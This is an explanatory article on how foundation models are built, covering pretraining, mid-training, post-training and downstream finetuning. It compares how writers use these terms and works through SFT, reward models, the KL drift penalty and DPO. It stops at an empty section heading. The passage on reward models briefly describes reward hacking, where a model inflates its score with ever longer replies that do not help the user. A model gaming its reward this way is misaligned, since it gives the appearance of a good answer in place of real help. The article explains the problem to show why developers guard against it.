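# Post-training and finetuning: who trains a foundation model at each stage, and for what purpose

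## The stages between raw text and a specialised model

A foundation model is a large neural network that one organisation trains on very broad data so that many others can use it for tasks nobody listed in advance. The language models behind chat assistants are a familiar example, and their developers build them in stages. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest training run, produces a network that predicts text. The same developer then does post-training, which turns the network into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. After the developer releases the model, a company or individual that had no part in building it may train it further for a particular job. This last step is finetuning in the narrow sense, though writers also use the word more loosely.

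Suppose a tenant asks a model, "My lease runs until June and I want to leave in March. Can my landlord keep the deposit?" How the model responds depends heavily on how many of these stages it has been through.

### Tokens, weights and a training step

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what it computes from the tokens it receives. A model has billions of weights, and training adjusts them.

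Given a stretch of text, the network produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training text shows which token really came next, and the loss for that position is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave it. Say the text reads "The tenant shall pay the" and the next word is "rent". If the network gave "rent" a probability of 2 percent, the loss is 3.91; at 60 percent it would be 0.51. The next-token loss is the average over all T positions:

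L = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

Developers often report perplexity, e^L, instead of L. O'Reilly Radar explains in an introduction to post-training that a perplexity of 50 means the predictions are on average as uncertain as a pick among 50 equally likely tokens. The 2 percent case above has this perplexity.

In a training step, the training program runs a batch of text through the network, computes the loss, and works out for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. These slopes together make up the gradient. Every weight then moves a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, write the step in its simplest form, with θ for the weights, J for the loss and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets how far the weights move:

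θ_new = θ_old − η ∇J(θ_old)

Optimisers used in practice, such as Adam, rescale the gradient first, but the idea is the same. After one step the probability of "rent" might be 2.01 percent. The step changes billions of numbers slightly, without storing a copy of the sentence, and these changes add up over many steps. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The family's 32-billion-parameter model processed about 8 million tokens per step, so its 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining took a little under 700,000 steps.

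Developers save the model's weights at intervals, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. Anyone who has a checkpoint can restart training from it with different data and a different loss function, and every later stage depends on this.

### Pretraining

The model developer carries out pretraining, using trillions of tokens and hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, to give the model broad knowledge and a general command of language. Most of the work goes into the data. According to O'Reilly Radar, developers may throw out 90 percent or more of what they collect from the web. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose pretraining data include about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, meaning text that other models generated.

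The result is a base model, which continues text. O'Reilly Radar gives the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Asked why people like golden retrievers, it might continue with the same question about labradors and poodles. That would be an absurd answer, but it is a good continuation of a page of links. Given the lease question, a base model of that kind might add "Can my landlord raise the rent before June?" and "Who pays for a broken boiler?", or continue the tenant's story as a forum post with an angry reply. It might also answer the question, since the web contains many answered questions, but the next-token loss doesn't specifically favour answers.

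To get an answer from GPT-3, users wrote out two or three questions with answers in a fixed layout and put their own question last, so that an answer became the most likely continuation. This workaround was effective but brittle. A stray space after the final "A:" changed the tokens the network received, and GPT-3 could then repeat one word over and over.

### Mid-training

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. The developer continues training its own unfinished base model on a smaller, better selected dataset to improve particular abilities, such as mathematics, code and the handling of long documents. Training still uses the next-token loss, as Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*. The term is recent, and *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024.

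The amount of mid-training varies widely. Olmo 3 had 100 billion tokens of it, followed by 50 or 100 billion more, depending on model size, to lengthen the text the model can take in at once. *K2-Horizon* reports about 1.9 trillion tokens in four stages, over which the maximum text length grew from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) gives a figure of hundreds of billions for coding models such as Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-5. Other developers do comparable work without calling it mid-training. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists a general run of 10 trillion tokens, a run of 1 trillion on a more strictly filtered part of the same data, and 0.9 trillion to extend the maximum text length, and counts all of it as pre-training.

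Liu and colleagues tested whether this stage does anything that post-training could not do alone, using small models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They replaced part of the general web text with specialised text partway through pretraining, then trained every model on the same target tasks. In the billion-parameter model, a mixture with 20 percent code lowered the final loss on Python code from 2.174 to 1.888. A mixture with 12 percent mathematics lowered the loss on school mathematics problems from 0.942 to 0.851, but did not improve the loss on Python. General instruction data had almost no effect on any task. The gain therefore seems to come from matching the data to the later task, at least at this size, which is far below that of commercial models.

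The same experiments distinguish mid-training from continued pretraining, which trains an existing model on text from one domain only. Mid-training keeps some general text in the mixture, while continued pretraining uses none. In the two smallest models, keeping the general text gave better results on both the target task and ordinary web text. According to Tu and colleagues, Meta kept 70 percent of the default mixture for its Llama 3 models and used new data for the other 30 percent.

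Mid-training also makes GPT-3 a somewhat outdated example of a base model. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in Olmo 3's mid-training data. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026), the second of five pretraining stages contains question-and-answer data, and the third adds records of software agents at work. A base model from 2026 would probably answer the tenant more often than GPT-3 did. It would still lack a settled manner or a consistent policy on which requests to decline.

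### Post-training and release

In post-training, the developer turns the finished base model into an assistant meant to be useful and safe for everybody. It trains the model on example conversations with good answers, on judgements about which answers are better, and by reinforcement learning against scores that programs assign. According to O'Reilly Radar, factual knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, while post-training governs which of that knowledge the model uses, its tone, and which requests it refuses. The developer also trains the model on fixed markers that show where a user's message begins and ends, so the lease question now arrives in a form that calls for a reply.

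The model would usually reply that leaving in March probably breaches the lease unless it has a break clause, and that a landlord can often deduct unpaid rent from a deposit, though the rules vary from place to place. The reply would also include questions about where the tenant lives and whether the lease mentions early termination, and a note that a local tenants' advice service could help.

Some of the change also shows up on benchmarks. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B on each of two open collections of about a million example conversations. Its average over 14 tests rose from 41.7 to 50.3 with one and to 51.4 with the other. On a test of short Python programs, the better collection raised its score from 35 to 59 percent. The much smaller SmolLM2-1.7B rose from 0.6 to 1.8 percent on the same test. This suggests that a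 million examples can bring out an ability the model gained in pretraining, but can do little where it gained almost none.

Each step of post-training produces a checkpoint. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the published checkpoints for OLMo-2-7B in order: the base model, the model after training on example answers, the model after training on preferences, and the final "Instruct" version. At release, the developer either publishes the weights or runs the model on its own machines and sells access. The developer may also keep training the model after release. After Olmo 3 came out, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and published the result as Olmo 3.1.

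### Finetuning by a downstream user

Most users of a model never finetune it, but suppose a law firm wants the released model to give answers that look like the firm's work. It has a few thousand of its own advice letters and some rented chips. It may train all the weights, or use LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small addition and leaves the original weights alone.

The firm's version would tend to answer the tenant as a junior lawyer there might. It would look for a break clause, state the deposit rules of the firm's jurisdiction with a citation, list the missing documents, and propose a letter to the landlord. The citation could still be wrong, because the next-token loss measures only how probable the firm's wording is under the model, not whether it is legally accurate.

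*Answering in the User's Variety* traces Zephyr-7B-β from a base model trained by the French company Mistral AI through two further checkpoints trained by a team at Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

### How much computing each stage takes

A rule of thumb gives the training compute of most runs, counted in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

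*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, explains where the 6 comes from. Each token passing through the network requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Computing the gradient takes about four more operations, which brings the total to 6. For Olmo 3's larger model, 6 × 32 billion parameters × 5.5 trillion tokens comes to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A mid-training run of 100 billion tokens adds less than 2 percent to that. If the law firm trains all the weights of the same model on two passes through 3,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, it uses about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the compute used in pretraining.

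Kaplan and colleagues left out of the rule a term that grows with the length of the text. This was reasonable for their 1,024-token inputs, but it probably understates the compute needed to train on inputs of 512,000 tokens. In models that use only some of their weights on each token, only the active weights count, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) specifies. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token, because the model has to generate its practice answers before it can train on them. The same 2026 paper adds one forward pass to generate the answers and another to compare them with a reference model. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) puts a forward pass at 2 operations per parameter, so the two extra passes raise the total from 6 operations per parameter to about 10.

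The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI rules treats 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and equates this with a billion-parameter model trained on a large dataset. The formula implies a dataset of about 17 trillion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter. An older rule for getting the best model out of a fixed training budget recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now use hundreds or thousands, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Olmo 3's larger model was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter.

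Elapsed time gives a slightly different result from the formula. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips to train the first reasoning version of their larger model, at a cost they put at $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went to the base model and 9 to post-training, where they ran the steps several times to find good settings. Olmo 3.1 took an extra 21 days on 224 chips, or about 12 percent of the chip time of the main pretraining run. O'Reilly Radar puts post-training at up to half of all compute for reasoning models, so Olmo 3 may be near the low end. At the other extreme of scale, Willison (2025) reports that nanochat, a teaching project by Andrej Karpathy, takes four hours and about $100 to train a small model that can just about hold a conversation.

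### Changing the weights and changing the prompt

The law firm could also get different answers to the lease question without any training. It could put a prompt with its house rules and a few sample letters before every question. Or it could set up retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages, say from tenancy law, and adds them to the prompt. Both methods change the model's input but not its weights, so their effect ends when the added text is removed. Finetuning produces a new checkpoint with changed weights, so every copy of that file includes the change.

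Prompting and finetuning also differ in when they use computation. A 32-billion-parameter model needs about 6.4 × 10^14 operations each time it processes ten thousand tokens of rules and sample letters. The finetuning run above takes as much computation as processing that prompt for 1,800 questions, and a busy firm might ask more than that in a month. Services that store a repeated prompt narrow the gap. Retrieval has the advantage when facts change. If parliament amends the deposit rules, the firm can replace a document the same day, whereas a finetuned model needs another training run.

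Developers can also combine these methods. O'Reilly Radar notes that a developer whose model gets facts wrong may use post-training to teach it to call a search tool. This changes the model's weights so that it can retrieve information later. The firm might finetune a model on the form of its letters and use retrieval to supply the law. The tenant's lease has to go into the prompt either way, because the firm receives it long after training ends.

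## What "post-training" and "finetuning" mean to different writers

Writers differ on whether the law firm's training run on its advice letters counts as post-training. The weights change in the same way whatever the run is called, but writers classify training runs by four different criteria and often don't say which one they are using.

Some writers distinguish the terms by who does the training, so a developer post-trains its model and a downstream user finetunes it. Others distinguish them by purpose, so making a model usable for everybody is post-training and making it good at tenancy law is finetuning. Surveys of the field tend to go by method and treat finetuning as one family of techniques within post-training. The simplest criterion is position in the pipeline, under which all training after pretraining is post-training. The first two criteria treat the terms as alternatives, while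 the last two make finetuning a part of post-training, so a single run can be both.

### How the words changed places

In language work, "fine-tuning" at first referred mainly to something a model's users did. *Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025) traces pretraining back to computer vision, where researchers trained one general model and then adapted it to many applications. It credits BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with making "pre-training and fine-tuning" the standard pattern for text. BERT doesn't write replies, so a team that wanted to sort customer reviews into positive and negative added one layer for that task and trained the whole network on labelled examples, often tens of thousands.

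"Post-training" then appeared as the name of an extra step before fine-tuning. In *BERT Post-Training for Review Reading Comprehension and Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted BERT to answer shoppers' questions from reviews of laptops and restaurants. They had few labelled examples, and BERT had learned from Wikipedia, which contains almost no opinions. They lacked the resources to pretrain a new model on reviews, so they took Google's weights and continued BERT's two pretraining tasks on unlabelled reviews. The model guessed hidden words and judged whether two passages came from the same document. In their example, a model that knows Wikipedia might complete "The ... is bright" with "sun", while in a laptop review the missing word could be "screen". They combined this with training on more than 100,000 general reading-comprehension questions, to teach the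 model to pick an answer out of a text. After this post-training, they fine-tuned the model on the review questions.

The order in 2019 was therefore pretraining, post-training, then finetuning. University researchers did the post-training on another organisation's model, for one commercial domain, and most of it resembled what is now called continued pretraining. The term now suggests a laboratory turning its own model into an assistant. The two uses share only the idea that the training comes after pretraining.

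Meanwhile, developers used "fine-tuning" for training they did on their own models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper Meta released with its models of that name, has "Fine-Tuned Chat Models" in its subtitle. Its chapter on fine-tuning covers supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model using scores based on human judgements of its answers. A later section is headed "Safety Fine-Tuning". The paper also describes ChatGPT and Claude as heavily fine-tuned to fit human preferences, training that OpenAI and Anthropic did themselves.

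A year later, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divided development into pre-training and a stage now called post-training, which a footnote defines as "any model training that happens outside of pre-training". The methods were similar to Llama 2's. Both papers describe supervised training on example answers, followed by rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers and trains on the best. For the preference step, Llama 2 also used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, while Llama 3 used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. The Llama 3 paper still uses the older term in its table of models, where a column headed "Finetuned" has a tick beside every Instruct version.

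Post-training had become a much larger job. Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, estimates the costs in *The state of post-training in 2025* (2025), an article in his newsletter, Interconnects. He puts the post-training of the first LLaMA at far less than $1 million, Llama 2 at $10 million to $20 million, and Llama 3.1 at more than $50 million, with a team of about 200 people. These are rough guesses, based largely on headcount and the price of data, but the upward trend is hard to doubt. A stage that large probably needed its own name, since "fine-tuning" suggests a small adjustment.

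"RLHF" became too narrow a name for post-training as a whole. Lambert (2025) recalls in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that much of the field's interest in early 2023 was in RLHF because it had made ChatGPT possible. RLHF has since become one of several components of post-training.

### By actor

In *The AI Engineering Stack*, a published excerpt from the first chapter of her book *AI Engineering* (2025), Chip Huyen writes: "Conceptually, post-training and fine-tuning are the same and can be used interchangeably." She adds that people sometimes use the words differently to signal different goals. It is usually called post-training when model developers do it, for example when OpenAI makes a model better at following instructions before release. It is called fine-tuning when application developers adapt the post-trained model to their own needs.

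Huyen reports that people choose between "post-training" and "finetuning" according to who does the training, but she doesn't argue that the terms name two different kinds of training. Her own definition of finetuning, continuing to train a previously trained model, would cover both.

There are still good reasons to define the terms by who does the training. Who ran a training job is normally on record, whereas its purpose may be mixed or unstated. A developer also has the base model, its training data and every intermediate checkpoint, while the law firm typically has only a finished model and knows about its earlier training from a published report, if there is one. And because responsibility falls on organisations, applying a law about modified models requires knowing who modified them.

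The problem is that the name then depends on who does the training. If Meta and a bank each ran the same script on the same Llama checkpoint, with the same data, they would get practically the same model, but Meta would have post-trained it and the bank would have finetuned it. Real cases like the bank's are not rare. The Allen Institute for AI built its Tülu 3 models on Llama 3.1, which Meta had pretrained, and in Interconnects Lambert calls Tülu 3 "our major post-training project" and estimates its cost at more than $1 million. The Hugging Face team that turned Mistral's base model into Zephyr also trained a model it had not pretrained, as do companies such as Cursor and Thomson Reuters. Few people in the field would insist on calling all of this work finetuning.

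### By purpose

Writers who define the terms by purpose tend to give one half of the distinction each. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the aims of post-training as following instructions, matching human preferences and improving particular capabilities. O'Reilly's *Chapter 2. Understanding Foundation Models*, the publisher's preview of another part of Huyen's book, likewise describes models as "post-trained to align with human preferences". Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Post-Training*, define fine-tuning as adapting a model to specific tasks or domains, such as sentiment analysis and medical diagnosis. Taken together, these definitions make post-training about general usability and fine-tuning about performance in one field.

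Distinguishing the terms by purpose has a justification that distinguishing them by who does the training lacks, because the goal determines what data to collect, what to test and what counts as damage. A developer with millions of users has to worry if training a model to be more polite makes it worse at algebra, while the law firm can accept a model that has become worse at poetry. Even Huyen's remark about model developers and application developers begins with goals, so who does the training may be mostly a convenient sign of the purpose.

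But O'Reilly's *Chapter 7. Finetuning*, the preview of Huyen's chapter on the subject, counts safety and instruction following as finetuning, while the other half of the reading assigns them to post-training. It first defines finetuning as adapting a model to a specific task. It then lists domain skills such as medical question answering, and adds that finetuning can strengthen safety and is most often used for instruction following.

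The preview may refer to particular output styles and formats, such as a company's own report template, rather than to following instructions in general. That reasonably answers the objection about instruction following, but not the one about safety.

The preview gives coding as an example of a domain-specific capability that finetuning can improve, while the Llama 3 paper gives it as an example of what post-training improves. Both are sensible, because coding is a specialism for a cookbook publisher but a basic function for a general assistant in 2026. Tie's survey defines post-training as adapting a model to "specific tasks or user requirements", which is close to what other writers mean by finetuning. The difference in purpose seems to be one of breadth, and nobody has fixed the point at which a domain becomes broad enough to be general.

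### By method

Kumar and colleagues divide post-training into fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and test-time scaling. Tie divides it into five branches: fine-tuning, alignment, reasoning, efficiency, and integration and adaptation. Lambert's textbook lists three optimisation methods: instruction or supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. In Interconnects, he calls the group corresponding to the third method "reinforcement finetuning", so every stage of post-training there is a kind of finetuning. Huyen similarly places supervised finetuning under post-training in the contents list of *AI Engineering*.

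Method is the most useful criterion for a team training a model, because it determines whether they need to write example answers, collect comparisons between answers or build a program that scores them. Anyone can also identify the method from the training code, without knowing who ran it or why.

Unfortunately the surveys don't agree on what the methods are:

- Preference training is a form of fine-tuning for Lambert. In Tie's scheme it belongs to alignment, a separate branch.
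- Reinforcement learning stands apart from fine-tuning for Kumar and colleagues. Tie lists "reinforcement fine-tuning" within the fine-tuning branch and reinforcement learning for reasoning in another.
- LoRA, the cheap method that most people would call finetuning without a second thought, comes under efficiency in Tie's survey.
- Lambert treats instruction finetuning and supervised finetuning as two names for one thing, while Tie describes them as distinct.

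Both surveys use "post-training" for almost anything that improves a pretrained model, including some methods that involve no training. Test-time scaling uses more computation while the model answers, for example by having it write out intermediate steps or by searching through several possible answers, but leaves the weights unchanged. Both surveys also include retrieval, which changes only the input.

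The phrase "post-training quantization" is another source of confusion. In it, "post-training" means "after training", and quantization means storing each weight with less precision to save memory. Huyen points out that this changes the weights but isn't considered training. She has also seen people call writing prompts "fine-tuning". Her example of the looser use of "training" is a journalist who "trained" ChatGPT to imitate her younger self by putting her childhood journals in the prompt.

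### By position

The footnote in the Llama 3 paper defines post-training by when it happens. Lambert's textbook does too, defining it as all training after the large-scale run on mainly web data. Neither definition depends on who does the training, so taken literally, both include the law firm's training.

The main advantage of this reading is its breadth. To apply it, one needs to know only that pretraining came first, not who the trainers work for or why they trained the model. It is also the only one of the four readings that fits the usage of both Xu and colleagues in 2019 and Meta in 2024 without making exceptions. Lambert uses it freely and calls specialising a model a lighter post-training recipe. On this reading, specialising a model differs from the work of frontier laboratories in scale.

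Defining post-training by its position, however, requires agreement on where pretraining ends, and mid-training has made that point hard to identify. The Llama 3 paper counts two late stages as pre-training, "continued pre-training" on long texts and annealing. In annealing, the developer lowers the learning rate towards zero while giving more weight to selected data. In one experiment, Meta annealed its 8-billion-parameter model on the practice problems of a school mathematics benchmark and improved its result on that benchmark by 24 percent. By most other criteria, that experiment would count as finetuning, though Meta did not train its final models on these problems. Lambert's opening chapter lists annealing and the rest of mid-training among the techniques that post-training teams use.

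The same chapter also defines post-training by its aim, to make models more useful for downstream tasks, and by its three methods. So one careful author defines the term by purpose, method and position within a few pages. This causes no problems there, because he writes mostly about training general assistants, where the three definitions cover nearly the same work.

### "Post-training" as a product

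Since 2025, companies that sell training services have used "post-training" to describe their customers' work. In Sequoia Capital's *When (and How) to Post-Train Your Own AI Models*, the chief executive of Fireworks, which provides a platform for building applications on models, tells an audience of company builders why post-training could matter to their businesses. Those customers are almost by definition downstream users, so if finetuning means training done by downstream users, the talk is entirely about finetuning.

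In an interview published by O'Reilly, Sharon Zhou and the interviewer, Ben Lorica, make little distinction between post-training and fine-tuning. Zhou, a vice-president for AI at the chip company AMD, defines post-training as training that gets a model to behave the way you want, and says it is what makes models usable. She applies the term to both frontier laboratories and ordinary enterprises, and once corrects "in fine-tuning" to "in post-training" mid-sentence. She describes university researchers using Tinker, a Thinking Machines service that lets people train models on large clusters without managing the machines, for post-training. Lorica describes Tinker as an interface for fine-tuning.

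Lorica also remembers the earlier generation of such services, where a customer uploaded labelled examples and soon got back a finetuned model. Those services offered supervised finetuning. Newer vendors also want to offer reinforcement learning, so a wider term is reasonable. "Post-training" is also good marketing, because it associates vendors with the makers of ChatGPT rather than with the older upload services.

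Zhou's advice also makes it harder to classify training by who does it. She recommends that most enterprises not attempt the bulk of post-training themselves. They can instead design a reinforcement learning environment, a practice setting in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores, and give it to a model provider. The enterprise then decides what the training is for, and the developer does the training. If post-training means training done by the developer, this counts, even if the skill matters to only one industry.

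### Four invented cases

The readings should differ on the cases below. To classify methods, the table uses Kumar and colleagues' distinction between finetuning on curated data and reinforcement learning.

| Case | By actor | By purpose | By method | By position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank trains a released chat model on 2,000 sample replies so that it is more polite to everyone | Finetuning | Post-training | Finetuning, as part of post-training | Post-training |
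| A laboratory trains its own model on tax law by reinforcement learning, with a program that checks the tax due | Post-training | Finetuning | Post-training, but not finetuning | Post-training |
| A university group turns a downloaded base model into a general assistant by RLHF | Finetuning | Post-training | Post-training, but not finetuning | Post-training |
| A hospital continues next-token training of an open-weight base model on ten million clinical notes | Finetuning | Finetuning | Finetuning, as part of post-training | Post-training for Xu and colleagues; arguably still pretraining by the Llama 3 paper's usage |

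Classifying training by who does it and classifying it by purpose give opposite answers for the bank, the laboratory and the university group. The bank is an outsider training a model's general behaviour, while the laboratory is a developer training a model for a specialised purpose. Only the hospital is both an outsider and a specialist, but it is unclear whether its continued pretraining counts as a stage after pretraining, because it has "pretraining" in its name and uses the same loss.

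The entries in the method column depend on whose terms we use. If we use Lambert's terms instead of Kumar and colleagues', the university's run becomes preference fine-tuning and the laboratory's becomes reinforcement finetuning. Classifying runs by position gives the most consistent answers, but it doesn't distinguish the bank from the laboratory, which readers often want to do.

Ordinary cases cause much less trouble because actor and purpose lead to the same term. By either criterion, a developer making its own base model into an assistant is doing post-training, and the law firm training a released model on its letters is finetuning. That agreement is probably why writers can switch between the criteria without anyone objecting. For a case like the bank's, it is safer to describe the run itself, for example by saying that the bank used supervised finetuning on the developer's released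 chat checkpoint, with 2,000 sample replies, to change the model's tone.

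## How model developers post-train a model

A developer that post-trains its own base model usually does supervised finetuning first, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. Each step normally starts from the checkpoint the previous step produced.

OpenAI set this pattern with InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022. The company hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and rank answers the model had generated. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the written answers and trained a second network to predict the rankings. It then used the second network's output as the score in reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

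For Tülu 3, released in 2024, the Allen Institute for AI kept the first step and changed the other two. It trained the model on preferences without a separate ranking network, then finished with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) criticize most published recipes for leaving out details another team would need, and name Tülu 3 as one of the few exceptions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the institute then used the same practices for its own OLMo 2 models.

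### The behaviour developers want

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model of that name, says that pretraining and mid-training gave the base model broad knowledge but did not settle how it should behave, how it should carry out long tasks, or how much computation it should use on an answer. Microsoft AI trained three specialist versions to fill these gaps, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness, safety, instruction following, honesty and style. Microsoft AI describes the balance between refusing unsafe requests and complying with ordinary ones as a key technical challenge.

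OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. It lists three aims: to release models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect OpenAI's licence to operate from legal and reputational damage. These aims can conflict, so the document gives priority to OpenAI's instructions, then the developer's, then the user's. "Developer" here means a business that builds on the model, such as the law firm that puts its house rules in the prompt. If those rules limit the assistant to housing law and the tenant asks for a poem, the model should normally follow the firm's rules.

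OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Most of the Model Spec consists of guidelines, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, and it prioritizes what developers and users want within fixed boundaries. OpenAI trains its models towards the Model Spec but acknowledges that its deployed models don't fully match it yet. The Model Spec is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI's post-training is for, but weaker evidence of how any particular model behaves.

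### Supervised finetuning

For supervised finetuning (SFT), the developer needs prompts paired with answers. The loss is the next-token loss from pretraining, restricted to the set A of tokens that belong to the answers:

L_SFT = −(1/|A|) Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t), summed over the tokens t in A

In the lease example, the model reads the tenant's question, but only the reply's tokens count towards the loss. If the question counted too, each training step would partly train the model to write tenants' questions.

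Chang and colleagues at Amazon collected 9.01 million public examples with 44.5 billion tokens, but only 27.0 billion tokens counted towards the loss after they excluded system instructions, user messages and tool output. The number of examples is also a poor measure of what the model is trained on. Mathematics and coding-agent data made up 19 percent of the examples but 49 percent of the counted tokens, because they contain written-out reasoning and long programming sessions.

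SFT produces a model that answers in a consistent format. In *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the developer uses SFT to teach skills including instruction following, reply layout and the correct use of conversation markers. The developer also adds successful solutions from early reinforcement learning runs to the SFT data.

Chang and colleagues at Amazon argue that SFT does much more than fix the format. They were building a general assistant, but they were outsiders because they started from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. After SFT alone, their model scored 90.8 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for strong school students, compared with 84.2 percent for Z.ai's own finished version. The result supports their argument, but some of the gain probably came from copying the methods of capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, which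 generated the reasoning in many of the public training examples.

SFT's loss treats the example answer as the only correct continuation. If the example reply to the tenant opens with "Probably", the loss penalizes the model for preferring "In most places", even if that opening is just as good. SFT also requires a person or a model to write a good answer first, which is often harder than judging two existing answers.

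### Reward models and the penalty for drift

In the older form of preference training, the developer collects prompts with two or more answers and a judgement of which is better. It uses them to train a reward model, usually a copy of a language model with a new output layer that produces one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. The standard loss for one pair is:

L_RM = −log σ( r(x, better) − r(x, worse) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

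The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a judge would pick the first reply. If the reward model gives 1.2 to a reply that asks about a break clause and 0.2 to one that says no, the difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73 percent. The loss is 0.31 if the judge preferred the first reply and 1.31 if the judge preferred the second.

The developer then lets the language model answer a large number of prompts and trains it to raise this quantity on average:

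r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current model gives to the answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, and its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. The constant β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become twenty times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.3 points.

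The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to the ones people judged. If judges tended to prefer thorough replies, the language model could raise its score by writing longer and longer replies, whether or not they helped the tenant. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

Human annotators scored each of several answers from 1 to 5, and Microsoft trained a version of its own base model as a reward model that writes out those scores as text. The reward for an answer is the probability that this model gives it a 5. Scores were noisier for answers later in the list, so Microsoft runs the reward model once per answer, rotating the list so that each answer comes first once.

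Microsoft AI combine this with AI judges, language models that grade answers against written criteria. A developer can rewrite the criteria in an afternoon, much faster than it can collect new human judgements. But the judges gave higher grades to longer answers and showy formatting, so Microsoft also penalised answers whose length fell outside a normal range for the prompt.

If a developer adds such scores together, fluent instructions for forging a landlord's signature might score well enough on quality to make up for a poor safety score. For some prompts, Microsoft therefore gives an unsafe answer the lowest possible reward and doesn't grade its quality. For others, it counts a less important score only when all the answers to a prompt tie on the more important one.

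### Direct preference optimisation

Training a reward model and then generating answers for it to score takes a lot of machinery. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut in 2023 called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It relies on the fact that the reinforcement learning problem above has an exact solution on paper:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best possible model π* takes the starting model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward answers. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it involves a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

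r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels, which leaves a loss that involves only the language model and its frozen copy:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log [ π(better | x) / π_ref(better | x) ] − β log [ π(worse | x) / π_ref(worse | x) ] )

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training makes the better answer 1.5 times as likely and the worse answer half as likely, the loss falls to 0.640 with β at 0.1. The developer needs no separate reward model and generates no answers during training. However, the pairs are fixed in advance and often come from other models, so they may not include the mistakes the model currently makes.

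Developers don't always need a judge to pick the better of two answers. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues paired each answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, and assumed that the larger model's answer was better.

They also tested whether the model learned anything from the comparison itself. A 7-billion-parameter development model averaged 70.3 over ten tests. Further SFT on the better answers alone lowered that average to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers paired with worse ones raised it to 72.9. This is a fairly strong argument that preference training does more than refine a model's style, at least for a model that has already been through extensive SFT.

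### Reinforcement learning on answers a program can check

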